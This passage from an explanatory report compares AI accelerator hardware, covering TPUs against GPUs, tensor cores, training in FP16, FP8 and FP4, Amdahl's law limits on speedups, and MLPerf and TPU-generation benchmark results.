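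Google's engineers replied that the P40 wasn't available in 2015 and that, like Maxwell, it lacked the error checking they needed. They also argued that a newer GPU should be compared with a newer TPU, and that faster memory alone would have tripled the TPU's speed for about 10 more watts per chip. These are good reasons to use the K80 as the baseline for Google's decision in 2015, but weaker reasons to treat the 15- and 29-fold figures as the TPU's general advantage over GPUs, because the K80 was a poor example of what a GPU designed for inference could do.

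Nvidia also pointed out that the P40 could both train and run networks, while Google still had to buy GPUs for training. Ian Buck, a vice president at Nvidia, told The Next Platform that a given amount of performance should cost far less on a GPU. He offered no figures, and Google has never published what a TPU cost. The Next Platform estimated the P40's street price at $4,700. A TPU was probably much cheaper to manufacture, since it was less than half the size of the Haswell chip. Sato and Young use a rule of thumb that halving a chip's area cuts its cost about eightfold. But Google also had to pay for the design, which only makes sense for a buyer who needs a very large number of chips.

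Google aimed for ten times the cost-performance of GPUs. With power as a stand-in for cost, the TPU beat that goal against the K80, delivering 14 to 16 times the performance per watt with the host included. Against the P40, a rough estimate from CNNs gives an advantage of only about 3 times for the chips alone.

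## Tests of tensor cores and narrower number formats

In May 2017, a month after the dispute over the TPU and the P40, Nvidia announced the V100, the first GPU with tensor cores. Tensor cores multiply matrices, as the TPU's matrix hardware does, but the V100 also kept the ordinary GPU cores. Researchers could therefore run the same multiplication with and without tensor cores on one chip, which avoids many of the arguments about baselines in the earlier comparisons.

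### One cycle of a tensor core

A tensor core computes D = A × B + C, where all four are 4 × 4 matrices. A and B hold FP16 numbers, while C and D can hold FP32 numbers. Each entry of D is the sum of four products and the matching entry of C. If a row of A is 1, 2, 0, 3, a column of B is 2, 1, 5, 1 and the entry of C is 10, the result is 2 + 2 + 0 + 3 + 10 = 17. The tensor core performs the 64 multiply-accumulates for all 16 entries in one clock cycle.

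For larger matrices, a program cuts the inputs into small tiles and uses C as the running sum. It splits a row of 4,096 numbers into 1,024 groups of four and adds each group's result to C.

The basic operation Nvidia offered programmers was a 16 × 16 matrix multiplication, carried out by 32 threads (strands of a program that the GPU runs side by side). They couldn't request a single 4 × 4 multiplication. Jia, Maggioni and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Volta GPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking*, examined the machine code and found that the compiler turns this 16 × 16 operation into 16 instructions. The threads form eight groups, each computing a 4 × 8 block of the result. The instructions come in four sets, each adding the contribution of a different slice of the inputs.

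### Splitting the gain between format and unit

The V100 has 640 tensor cores, which together do 40,960 multiply-accumulates per cycle. At 1.53 billion cycles per second, and counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations, that gives a peak of 125 trillion operations per second. The table compares this with the chip's ordinary cores and with the P100, Nvidia's previous data-centre GPU.

| Peak (trillion operations per second) | FP32, ordinary cores | FP16, ordinary cores | FP16, tensor cores |
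|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 10.6 | 21.2 | none |
| V100 (2017) | 15.7 | 31.4 | 125 |

On the V100, moving from FP32 to FP16 doubles the peak speed, and moving from ordinary cores to tensor cores quadruples it again, for a total factor of eight. The V100's tensor cores have nearly 12 times the peak speed of the P100 in FP32, because the V100's ordinary cores are also 1.5 times as fast as the P100's. A developer who already used FP16 on a P100 gained at most a factor of six by switching to the V100's tensor cores.

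The factor of four depends partly on the number format. An FP32 multiplier handles 24 binary digits and an FP16 multiplier handles 11, so by the square rule the FP32 multiplier needs nearly five times the circuitry. Nvidia probably could not have fitted 40,960 FP32 multipliers onto the chip.

The next generation, the A100 of 2020, added BF16 and TF32. TF32 numbers take up 32 bits in memory, but the tensor core uses only as many significant digits as FP16 has when it multiplies them. Programs written for FP32 could therefore use the tensor cores with little or no change, at a peak of 156 trillion operations per second, compared with 19.5 trillion on the A100's ordinary cores. The H100 added FP8 in 2022, and Blackwell GPUs added FP4 from 2024. The peaks below come from *tcFFT* (2021) for the first two chips and *Delta-Matching* (2026) for the others. The figures for Rubin are preliminary.

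| Tensor-core peak (trillion operations per second) | FP16 or BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | none | none |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | none | none |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 1,979 | none |
| B200 (2024) | 2,200 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |

Peak speed rose 280-fold from the V100 in FP16 to Rubin in FP4, but only 32-fold at 16 bits. Recent progress at 16 bits has been slower than it appears in the table, because the B200 consists of two chips sold as one GPU, each only about 11% faster in BF16 than an H100. Rubin is 1.8 times as fast as the B200 in BF16 and 3.9 times as fast in FP8 and FP4.

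### Measured speeds

Markidis, Chien and colleagues (2018), in *NVIDIA Tensor Core Programmability, Performance & Precision*, multiplied large square matrices on a V100 with Nvidia's library. Their card ran at a slightly lower clock speed, so its peak was 112.7 trillion operations per second. The tensor cores reached 83 trillion, or 74% of the peak, which was about six times the speed of the ordinary cores in FP32 and three times their speed in FP16.

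The tensor cores' peak speed is eight times that of the ordinary cores, so the measured gain was smaller than the peaks would suggest. The FP32 multiplication took about 80 milliseconds, or 13.7 trillion operations per second, which is 97% of the ordinary cores' peak at that clock speed. The tensor cores ran further below their peak. Markidis and colleagues found that memory traffic still had a large effect on speed.

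The gain also depended heavily on the program. When Markidis and colleagues called the tensor cores directly, without first copying data into the GPU's fast on-chip memory, the program ran no faster than one using the ordinary cores in FP32. Using that memory made it about five times as fast. In a test with many separate 16 × 16 multiplications, the tensor cores reached only 4 trillion operations per second, less than 4% of their peak, but were still 2.5 to 12 times as fast as Nvidia's FP32 library. These timings exclude the conversion of the inputs from FP32 to FP16.

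Ordinary cores could also run faster than they did in a typical program. Jia and colleagues rewrote the machine code of a small FP32 multiplication so that its instructions no longer competed for the same registers, which made the multiplication 15% faster. A comparison that used the compiler's version as its baseline would have overstated the tensor cores' advantage by that amount.

*Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) repeats such tests on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. In short tests with random inputs and running sums in FP32, the tensor cores reached 665 trillion operations per second in FP16, 88% of the peak of 756.5 trillion, and 1,417 trillion in FP8, 94% of the peak of 1,513 trillion. Reaching these speeds requires instructions that only Hopper GPUs support. The older instructions, which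 also run on the A100, reached 63% of the peak on average. For FP16, an unchanged program would run 1.6 times as fast on the H800 as on the A100, and one rewritten to use the new instructions would run 2.2 times as fast.

The H800 couldn't sustain those speeds on random numbers, because it reached its 350-watt power limit and lowered its clock speed. FP16 speed fell to about 590 trillion operations per second. With matrices of zeros, the chip drew less than 200 watts, because circuits use little energy when their inputs don't change. FP8 remained twice as fast as FP16 at the power limit, so it also did twice as much work per joule.

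On Blackwell GPUs, FP4 peaks have been harder to reach. In *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler (2026) measured large matrix products in several formats. On the B300, a later Blackwell GPU, FP4 ran at less than a third of its advertised peak, while every other result was at least half. A newer version of Nvidia's library raised FP4 on the B300 to about half. The FP4 fractions are approximate because Mazumder and colleagues had to derive the peak from a figure for a whole rack.

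### Why a whole program gains less

Tensor cores speed up matrix products and leave the rest of a program as it was. Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original running time spent on the part that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that part gets. Suppose a training run takes 100 hours, of which 80 are spent on matrix products. If tensor cores make the products eight times as fast, those 80 hours shrink to 10. With the other 20 hours unchanged, the run takes 30 hours, an overall speedup of 3.3 times. With infinitely fast tensor cores, the overall speedup would be 5 times.

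The law also explains why each later format brings a smaller speedup. In the 30-hour run, matrix products take only a third of the time. If FP8 doubles their speed again, the run falls from 30 to 25 hours, making it only 1.2 times as fast.

Numbers with half as many bits also take half as long to move, so operations that wait for memory can run up to twice as fast. If all of the other 20 hours in the FP16 run sped up this much, the total would fall to 20 hours and the speedup would be 5 times. Converting numbers between formats adds work, which reduces the speedup.

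Conversion takes up a large share of the time when matrices are small. In the Hopper tests, multiplication took only a quarter of the time in an FP8 layer with matrices of 4,096 rows and columns, and FP8 was slower than FP16 on small matrices. With 16,384 rows and columns, multiplication took 85% of the time and FP8 was almost twice as fast as FP16. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture* also reports tests of complete language model layers, in which FP8 was faster only for the larger layers, and always by less than a factor of two.

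AMD's GPUs have the same problem. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) reports that an FP8 training step on the MI300A was only 1.15 times as fast as a BF16 step, even though large matrix products kept nearly all of the speedup that FP8 instructions offer. Converting between number formats made the GPU start 1.65 times as many small programs per step. Combining each conversion with the operation before or after it would avoid much of this overhead.

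Software can also create or hide a gain. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) ran a language model with 70 billion weights on eight B200 GPUs. FP8 was 34% to 36% faster than FP16, but BF16 was faster than both. FP16 and BF16 have the same peak speed on this chip, so FP8's apparent advantage came from a poor FP16 program. On two clusters with identical B300 GPUs, FP8 sped up a smaller model by 19% and 7%. The results differed because one cluster ran an unfinished version of the serving software.

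### Training with 16-bit numbers

A faster format is only useful if the network still learns. FP16 causes problems in training because it has few digits and a narrow range. Between 1 and 2, its values are 1/1,024 apart, so if a weight is 1 and the program adds 0.0001, the sum rounds back to 1. After 10,000 such steps, the weight is still 1 when it should be 2. The smallest positive number in FP16 is about 0.00000006, and many of the gradients, the numbers used to update each weight, are smaller than that and become zero.

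Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, solved these problems with three techniques:

- **Master weights.** The program keeps a copy of every weight in FP32 and applies the small changes to it. At each step it rounds this copy to FP16 for the matrix products.
- **Loss scaling.** The program multiplies the network's measured error, the loss, by a constant such as 8 before working backwards through the layers. All gradients grow by the same factor, which lifts small ones into FP16's range. The program divides by the constant again before it changes the weights.
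- **FP32 sums.** The hardware multiplies FP16 numbers but adds up the products in FP32, as a tensor core can.

The master copy takes extra memory, but most of the memory in training holds the results passed between layers, which are now half as large. Total memory use therefore falls by nearly half.

Narang and colleagues compared mixed-precision training with FP32 training, keeping all other settings the same. On six image-recognition networks the accuracy differed by less than 0.3 percentage points, and mixed precision was slightly better on five of them. ResNet-50, for example, scored 76.04% with mixed precision and 75.92% with FP32. None of these six networks needed loss scaling, but a network for locating objects in images failed to train without it and matched FP32 when the loss was scaled by a factor of 8. Without master weights, a speech recogniser lost 80% of its accuracy relative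 to FP32.

The paper has less evidence on speed than on accuracy. On the V100, individual operations ran two to six times as fast in mixed precision as in FP32, but Narang and colleagues left timing whole training runs to future work because the software was still at an early stage. Most of the authors worked at Nvidia, but the accuracy results cover many kinds of network, and mixed precision has since become standard practice.

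BF16 made the method simpler by removing the need for loss scaling. It has the same range as FP32, so small gradients don't round to zero as they do in FP16 (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). In that textbook's example, every FP16 gradient in the first layer became zero without scaling, and over a third still did after scaling by 65,536.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

FP8 can represent very few values. In the variant with four bits for the exponent and three for the digits, pi rounds to 3.25, and the largest number is 448. A program therefore has to multiply each matrix by a scale factor to fit it into this range. If a matrix contains one unusually large value, the factor needed to fit that value pushes the small ones towards zero.

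DeepSeek-V3 was the first large open model to use FP8 in training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), most of its matrix products ran in FP8. To limit the damage from outliers, DeepSeek gave a separate scale factor to each group of 128 neighbouring values in a layer's input and to each block of 128 × 128 weights. An outlier therefore affects only its own group or block.

A second problem was that Hopper's tensor cores keep only about 14 bits of a running sum in FP8 mode, so small errors build up when the sum has thousands of terms. DeepSeek's program moves the partial sum to the ordinary cores after every 128 terms and adds it to an FP32 total there.

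Large parts of the training stayed in wider formats. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists the first and last layers, attention, normalisation and the step that chooses which parts of the network to use. The master weights and their gradients stayed in FP32, according to *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025). In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's engineers report an accuracy loss of less than 0.25% relative to BF16 in trials on models with 16 and 230 billion weights.

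*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) is more sceptical of FP8. It argues that earlier FP8 methods were too unstable to save money, and that DeepSeek would otherwise not have needed to write its own low-level code. It also warns that a method can work on well-known tasks and settings but fail on new ones. DeepSeek's results address the concern about instability for one careful implementation, but they don't show that the method would work on new tasks and settings.

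The speed gain from FP8 is modest. *Delta-Matching* cites Nvidia's figure that matrix products on Hopper run about 1.7 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16. If those products took 80% of a BF16 run, the whole run would be about 1.5 times as fast. Attention and other parts that remain in BF16 limit the gain further. Blackwell's tensor cores can apply scale factors to small groups of numbers in hardware, which removes some of the extra work DeepSeek had to program by hand.

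### Training with 4-bit numbers

FP4 needs even smaller groups. Blackwell's NVFP4 format uses groups of 16 numbers. The GPU also supports MXFP4, which uses groups of 32 and allows only powers of two as scale factors (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025, *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*).

Training recipes also use stochastic rounding and Hadamard transforms, both of which take extra time. Stochastic rounding picks one of the two nearest values at random, so that 2.25 becomes 2 three-quarters of the time and 3 otherwise, and the errors average out over many steps. A Hadamard transform mixes the numbers within a group, which spreads an outlier over all of them.

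The longest published comparison is in Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), which describes a model with 12 billion weights trained in NVFP4 on 10 trillion tokens, with 16% of its main layers kept in BF16. Its loss stayed close to that of an FP8 version, although a small gap opened late in training. Switching to BF16 near the end narrowed this gap. The NVFP4 model matched the FP8 version on most tests but was slightly worse at coding. Nvidia has since used NVFP4 to train its Nemotron 3 models on up to 25 trillion tokens, again with some sensitive layers in BF16.

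Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, measured speed as well as accuracy, on a model with 8 billion weights:

| Method | Tokens per second per GPU | Compared with BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | 1.0× |
| NVFP4 with Nvidia's software | 27,600 | 1.5× |
| MXFP4 with Hu's software | 37,200 | 2.0× |
| Fastest FP4 version | 37,900 | 2.0× |

On a B200, peak speed in FP4 is four times that in BF16, so the speedup achieved was at most half the theoretical maximum. Hu's faster versions save time mainly by combining the conversion to FP4 with neighbouring steps. By Amdahl's law, overall speed would double if the work that took two-thirds of the original time ran four times as fast. However, the MXFP4 run ended with a loss 2.11% higher than the BF16 run's.

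*Full-Stack FP4* (2026) also uses FP4 for attention and for part of the step that updates the weights. Its 3-billion-weight model finished training with a loss 0.84% higher than with BF16 and scored 0.1 percentage points lower on average in tests. If such methods prove reliable, they could matter more than faster tensor cores, because they shrink the part of the program that those cores don't speed up, which limits the total gain under Amdahl's law.

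That result comes from training on only 64 billion tokens, and Hu's from 160 billion. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares several recipes over a trillion tokens and finds that their ranking settles only late in training. Short tests can reveal a recipe that fails outright, but not one that slowly falls behind. The best recipe closed only part of the gap to BF16.

Rounding a finished model to FP4 does more damage than training it in FP4. When Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran ran the language model Mistral 7B with FP4 weights without training it in FP4, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 8.2%. With FP8 it rose by 1.9%. The 0.84% loss gap in *Full-Stack FP4* also corresponds to a perplexity increase of about 1.9%.

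### What counts as the same operation

A 4-bit multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, just like a 32-bit one. One way to compare them is to count the 4-bit multiplications needed to produce the 32-bit result.

An FP32 number has 24 significant binary digits and a BF16 number has eight, so an FP32 number can be written as the sum of three BF16 numbers. Multiplying two such sums takes 3 × 3 = 9 products. Rubin's peak BF16 speed is 31 times its peak FP32 speed, but needing nine BF16 products for each FP32 product reduces the advantage to 3.4 times. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) reports that in tests on a GB200, a Blackwell system, this method was more than twice as fast as ordinary FP32 multiplication and, for large matrices, about 40% more energy-efficient.

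Markidis and colleagues had tried something similar on the V100. They split each FP32 number into two FP16 numbers and did four multiplications, which cut the rounding error about tenfold but was still less accurate than FP32. The procedure took 25% less time than FP32 on the ordinary cores, so the tensor cores' speed advantage fell from sixfold to about 1.3-fold. Better code would have made it faster, since the four multiplications took five times as long as one.

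Mazumder and colleagues calculated how many products in narrower formats are needed to replace one in FP64, the 64-bit format that many scientific programs use. For large matrices, it takes 16 products in INT8, 30 in FP8 or 59 in FP4. A B200 runs FP4 twice as fast as FP8 but needs about twice as many products to get the same result, so switching from FP8 to FP4 gains almost nothing.

Their FP4 method was still up to 83 times as fast as the B300's own FP64 hardware, mostly because Nvidia had cut that hardware back. Zand and colleagues report that FP64 performance fell from about 37 trillion operations per second on the B200 to 1.25 trillion on the B300. One scientific program ran 16 times slower on the newer chip. Some of the speed in narrow formats therefore comes from making the chip slower for other uses.

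The time it takes to train a neural network to the same quality is a better test of a narrow format than exact answers, because networks don't need most of the digits that these formats drop. If FP4 processes tokens twice as fast as BF16 but needs 20% more of them to reach the same loss, training is about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). FP16 with master weights does well on this test because it matched FP32's accuracy without extra training. FP4's gain is less certain, since most speed measurements compare runs on the same number of tokens, even if the resulting quality differs. In the MI300A test, for example, the loss with an untuned FP8 method was up to 36% higher than with BF16, so the 1.15-fold speedup per step may not have reduced the time needed to reach the same loss.

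### Matrix units in other chips

AMD's data-centre GPUs have also had matrix units, called Matrix Cores, since 2020, and Intel builds similar units into its GPUs. These units differ in the matrix sizes and number formats they handle, but they all spread the overhead of one instruction over many multiply-accumulates.

Intel has also included a matrix unit, called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), in its server CPUs since 2023. Each core has eight tile registers, each holding up to 16 rows of 64 bytes, and one instruction multiplies two tiles and adds the result to a third. With full BF16 tiles, that instruction performs 8,192 multiply-accumulates. In INT8, a core can do 2,048 operations per cycle with AMX, compared with 256 using its vector instructions. Both figures are for the same number format, so the whole eightfold gain comes from the matrix unit.

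A CPU with 56 cores, each with a matrix unit and running at 2 billion cycles per second, has a theoretical BF16 peak of about 115 trillion operations per second. This is close to the FP16 peak of 125 trillion for the V100, the first GPU with matrix units. The V100's ordinary cores reach only a quarter of its tensor cores' peak in FP16. The CPU has only about a third of the V100's memory bandwidth, so it would be much slower on work that reads many weights and uses each only a few times.

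## Benchmarks and operating data from whole systems since 2017

Large models train on thousands of chips, so a test of matrix multiplication on one GPU measures only part of a system's performance. A system can gain less than its chips do, because it also has to store, move and prepare data. It can gain more if a new chip removes a delay that peak speed doesn't reflect.

### Memory, links, software and failures

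Google's second TPU, from 2017, had a peak speed of 46 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, half the first TPU's 92 trillion with 8-bit integers. It still ran LSTM0, a network limited by memory on the first TPU, 5.6 times as fast with the same batch size and 11 times as fast with larger batches. Google's engineers had switched to High Bandwidth Memory, which delivered 20 times as many bytes per second as the first TPU's memory.

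The amount of memory matters too. Wang, Wei and Brooks (2019), in *Benchmarking TPU, GPU, and CPU Platforms for Deep Learning*, found that some matrix products ran three times as fast on TPU v3 as on TPU v2, although the peak speed they list for it is only 2.3 times as high. TPU v3 has twice the memory, so it can hold batches twice as large and use each weight twice as often per fetch from memory. Wang and colleagues inferred that its bandwidth was also 1.5 times as high, and 2 × 1.5 gives the threefold gain.

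Linking chips usually slows each of them down, because they have to combine their weight changes after each training step before any of them can continue. On the second-generation TPU, utilisation for the best fully connected networks (MLPs) fell from 100% on one core to 62% on eight. Larger batches reduced this drop, because they add arithmetic without adding weight changes to exchange.

Google built four fast links into each chip, and they took up 13% of its area. On 1,024 third-generation TPUs, four of Google's six production programs ran at 96% to 99% of the ideal speed, which is 1,024 times the speed of one chip. The other two, which spend much of their time looking up entries in large tables, reached only 14% and 40%.

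The host CPU can also be the bottleneck. When Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with 16-bit numbers, the TPU had to wait for the host to decode and resize images. Training would have been 34% faster without that wait. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers had moved the bottleneck from the TPU to the CPU.

Failures matter more as systems grow. If each of 10,000 chips fails once in five years on average, one of them fails about every four and a half hours. The others then have to stop, and the program resumes from its last saved copy of the weights. Google aims for its newest training chip, TPU 8t, to do useful work over 97% of the time, according to Vahdat. At 97%, a 60-day run would still lose almost two days.

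### A university comparison of TPU, GPU and CPU

Wang, Wei and Brooks worked at Harvard and did not sell any of the chips they tested, though Google gave them access to its TPUs and helped fund the work. They wrote a program, ParaDnn, that generates thousands of networks of different shapes, with 10,000 to nearly a billion weights. Chip designers can tune hardware for a few well-known networks, but they can't easily tune it for every shape ParaDnn produces. The researchers also trained six real networks.

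The study compared a TPU v2 board with one Nvidia V100 GPU and a 16-core Intel CPU rented from Google. It used a whole TPU board, which has four chips, because Google rented out nothing smaller. The board's peak is 180 trillion operations per second, against 125 trillion for the V100 and 2 trillion for the CPU.

| Network | Best choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | TPU, in every case | They reuse weights at many positions and fill the TPU's grid |
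| Fully connected, large batches | TPU | Large batches keep the grid busy |
| Fully connected, large layers and small batches | GPU | It has more bandwidth per core and divides small batches more easily |
| Fully connected, the very largest | CPU | They fit in its 120 GB of memory, but not in the GPU's 16 GB or the 8 GB of a TPU core |
| Recurrent (such as LSTMs) | TPU, by up to 20 times | It is better at matrix products, though its lead shrinks when table lookups grow |

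On the real networks, the TPU board was 3 to 6.8 times as fast as the GPU. Dividing by the board's four chips gives 0.75 to 1.7 times per chip, so the two kinds of chip were roughly equal. A single TPU chip would do somewhat better than a quarter of a board, because it wouldn't lose time communicating with other chips.

The GPU's software also affected the result. On ResNet-50, the TPU was 6.2 times as fast as the GPU when the GPU ran Google's version of the network, but 4.2 times as fast when compared with the speed Nvidia had published for its own version. Wang and colleagues couldn't reproduce Nvidia's speed because it relied on unreleased libraries.

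On recurrent networks, the CPU reached up to 46% of its peak speed, while the TPU stayed below 26% and the GPU below 9%. The CPU was still slow because its peak was only 2 trillion operations per second, and 46% of that is less than 1 trillion. The GPU's peak was 125 trillion, 9% of which is about 11 trillion.

Software updates changed the results more than the choice between TPU and GPU did. In seven months of 2018, updates to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, made a tenth of the fully connected networks at least 7 times as fast on the same TPU, and a tenth of the simplest recurrent networks at least 9.7 times as fast. Switching from the baseline's 32-bit numbers to 16-bit ones may account for a factor of up to about 1.8 in these speedups. Nvidia's software improved less in most cases, probably because it was already mature.

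### How MLPerf works

MLPerf, which began in 2018, is the most widely used set of benchmarks for AI hardware and the best source for newer comparisons of TPUs and GPUs. Each training task fixes a model, a dataset and a level of quality, and the score is the time a system takes to reach that quality. MLCommons (2026), the industry group that runs MLPerf, describes the tasks as tests of full systems, with open code and peer review.

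The sellers run the tests themselves. In the closed division they all train the same reference model, but they choose which tasks to enter and how many chips to use, so the headline times are a poor measure of individual chips. The tasks are also too short to show much about failures. In November 2026 the fastest entry for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, took 1.38 minutes on 10,240 GPUs, or about 236 GPU-hours. DeepSeek itself used about 2.8 million GPU-hours on the model.

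The rules can also hide or create differences. MLPerf counts the time spent checking a model's accuracy, and for ResNet-50 it required a check after every four passes through the data, far more often than developers normally would. Google's engineers found that 1,024 TPUs trained ResNet-50 at 52% of the ideal speed under these rules, compared with 77% in an earlier test that left out the checks.

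The program used on each chip matters even more. In the round of May 2019, a V100 was 1.9 times as fast as a TPU v2, and a TPU v3 was 1.8 times as fast. On Google's own production programs, the TPU v3 was again 1.8 times as fast as the TPU v2, but the V100 was only 0.4 times as fast. The TPU v3 was therefore more than four times as fast as the V100 on these programs, mainly because they used FP32 on the GPU, which is eight times slower than FP16 on its tensor cores.

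### More chips, new chips and better software

In November 2023 MLCommons announced that the best training results had improved by up to 49 times in five years. That figure combines the effects of larger systems, better chips and better software. No single figure covers 2018 to 2026, because MLCommons has since replaced all of the original tasks. Recent rounds make it possible to separate these three effects, at least for DeepSeek-V3.

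The table combines results from Nvidia (2026), Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* and, for Google's Ironwood chips, IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*. The June result comes from Nvidia's report on the previous round. GB300 is a system built on Blackwell GPUs. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by the time, so a lower number means each chip did more in the same time.

| System | Round (2026) | Chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
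|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | June | 8,192 | 2.02 | 16,500 |
| GB300 | November | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,200 |
| GB300 | November | 8,192 | 1.53 | 12,500 |
| GB300 | November | 10,240 | 1.38 | 14,100 |
| Ironwood TPU | November | 2,048 | 5.03 | 10,300 |
| Ironwood TPU | November | 4,096 | 2.62 | 10,700 |
| Ironwood TPU | November | 8,192 | 1.70 | 13,900 |
| Rubin | November | 256 | 16.12 | 4,100 |
| Rubin | November | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,200 |

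**Better software.** With 8,192 GB300 GPUs, the time fell from 2.02 to 1.53 minutes in five months, a 1.3-fold speedup. Software improvements probably account for most of it, although the two clusters may also have had different networks. Across all tasks, Hardwareluxx puts the gains on unchanged hardware at 20% to 85% for Nvidia and about 20% for AMD.

Going from 1,024 to 8,192 GB300 GPUs, an eightfold increase, made training only 5.2 times as fast, so the same work took about 1.5 times as many chip-minutes. Google's chips also showed diminishing returns. Doubling from 2,048 to 4,096 chips made training 1.92 times as fast, but doubling again to 8,192 sped it up by only another 1.54 times.

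**New chips.** Rubin was 1.9 times as fast as GB300 when each system used 1,024 GPUs. Nvidia reports that it was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast on the other six tasks. Rubin's peak FP8 speed is 3.5 times that of GB300, so these training runs showed less than half of the improvement in peak speed, at least with the first version of the software.

The record time for DeepSeek-V3 fell from 2.02 to 1.38 minutes between June and November, a 1.46-fold speedup. Software and other changes at 8,192 GPUs made it 1.32 times faster, and adding 2,048 GPUs made it a further 1.11 times faster. None of the speedup came from new chips, because both records used Nvidia's GB300.

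Efficiency contributed even less to another record. In November 2025, 5,120 Blackwell GPUs trained the language model Llama 3.1 405B to the target in 10 minutes, according to Nvidia. By June 2026 the best time had fallen to 7.07 minutes, but that run used 8,192 GPUs and 13% more chip-minutes.

Nvidia's GB300 was 11% faster than Google's Ironwood at 8,192 chips, the largest size they had in common, and GB300's peak FP8 throughput is about 8% higher. At smaller sizes GB300's lead was probably nearer 20%, since 1,024 of its GPUs used 8,200 chip-minutes and 2,048 Ironwoods used 10,300. Hardwareluxx warns against treating such results as comparisons of chips alone, because servers, networks and software also differ.

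Inference has improved faster than training. The best result per chip for the language model DeepSeek-R1 rose 5.7-fold in the year to September 2026, according to electrikman.ru's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026). MLCommons attributes the rise to a combination of new chips, narrower number formats and better software. Nvidia says Rubin's gain over GB300 on this model is up to 2.5 times. If Rubin set the record, the remaining factor of about 2.3 came from other sources.

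### Google's first training chips

TPU v2 and v3 were Google's first chips for training. Both multiply BF16 numbers and add up the products in FP32. TPU v3 has twice as many matrix units as TPU v2 but is only 6% larger, because Google's engineers had learned to lay out the parts more tightly. It uses 1.6 times as much power as TPU v2 and needs liquid cooling.

The TPU v3 and the V100, a GPU with tensor cores, were about equally fast in MLPerf. Google's engineers estimated from chip size, power and Google's own rental prices that the TPU cost only half to three-quarters as much. By that estimate, it delivered 1.3 to 2 times as much performance per dollar, far less than the tenfold advantage Google had wanted from its first chip.

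Google also claimed that its TPU supercomputers had up to ten times the performance per watt of the most efficient general-purpose supercomputers. The TPUs ran AlphaZero, a program that learns board games, using 16- and 32-bit numbers. The general-purpose supercomputers ran Linpack, a standard test that solves large systems of equations, using 64-bit numbers. Google's engineers acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect.

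Differences in number format could account for the whole gap. Japan's ABCI, one of the machines that TPU v3 beat tenfold, has 4,352 V100 GPUs. Each V100 has a peak of about 7.8 trillion operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic and 125 trillion on its tensor cores, 16 times as many. The tenfold result therefore shows how much performance is lost when a scientific computer does neural-network arithmetic at full precision, but almost nothing about how TPUs compare with GPUs. Another comparison, with an older Chinese design called Tianhe-2A, found a gap of up to 44 times.

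The types of networks Google ran changed quickly. Recurrent networks made up 29% of its TPU inference workload in 2016, but only 2% of its training on TPU v4 in October 2022. Transformers, the type behind today's language models, rose from zero to 57% over the same period. Google's researchers published the Transformer design only in the year TPU v2 went into use, but the chip could run Transformers because, like earlier networks, they consist mostly of matrix products.

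In their paper on the lessons of three TPU generations, Jouppi and colleagues report that neural networks grow about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a network would be 3.4 times as large after three years, so a new chip needs spare memory and speed. They also advise designers to minimise the total cost of owning a chip, including its electricity, rather than its purchase price.

### From TPU v2 to the eighth generation

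All the figures in this table are Google's own or follow from its specifications. TPU v5p and Trillium belong to different product lines, so Google compares Trillium's efficiency with that of v5e, a smaller chip.

| Chip | Peak per chip (trillion operations per second) | Format | Performance per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 (2017) | 46 | BF16 | baseline |
| TPU v3 (2018) | 123 | BF16 | about 1.7× v2 (peak speed, rated power) |
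| TPU v4 (2020) | 275 | BF16 | 2.7× v3 (measured) |
| TPU v5p (2023) | 459 | BF16 | not published |
| Trillium (2024) | 918 | BF16 | 1.67× v5e |
| Ironwood (2025) | 2,307 | BF16 | |
| Ironwood (2025) | 4,614 | **FP8** | 2× Trillium |
| TPU 8t (2026) | 12,600 | **FP4** | up to 2× Ironwood |
| TPU 8i (2026) | 10,100 | **FP4** | up to 2× Ironwood |

The number format changed at the last two steps, inflating the advertised gain both times. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces major computing boost with Ironwood chip, new hypercomputer upgrades* (2025) reports that Ironwood has five times Trillium's computing power. That figure matches Ironwood's FP8 peak divided by Trillium's BF16 peak. The gain is 2.5 times when both chips are measured in BF16.

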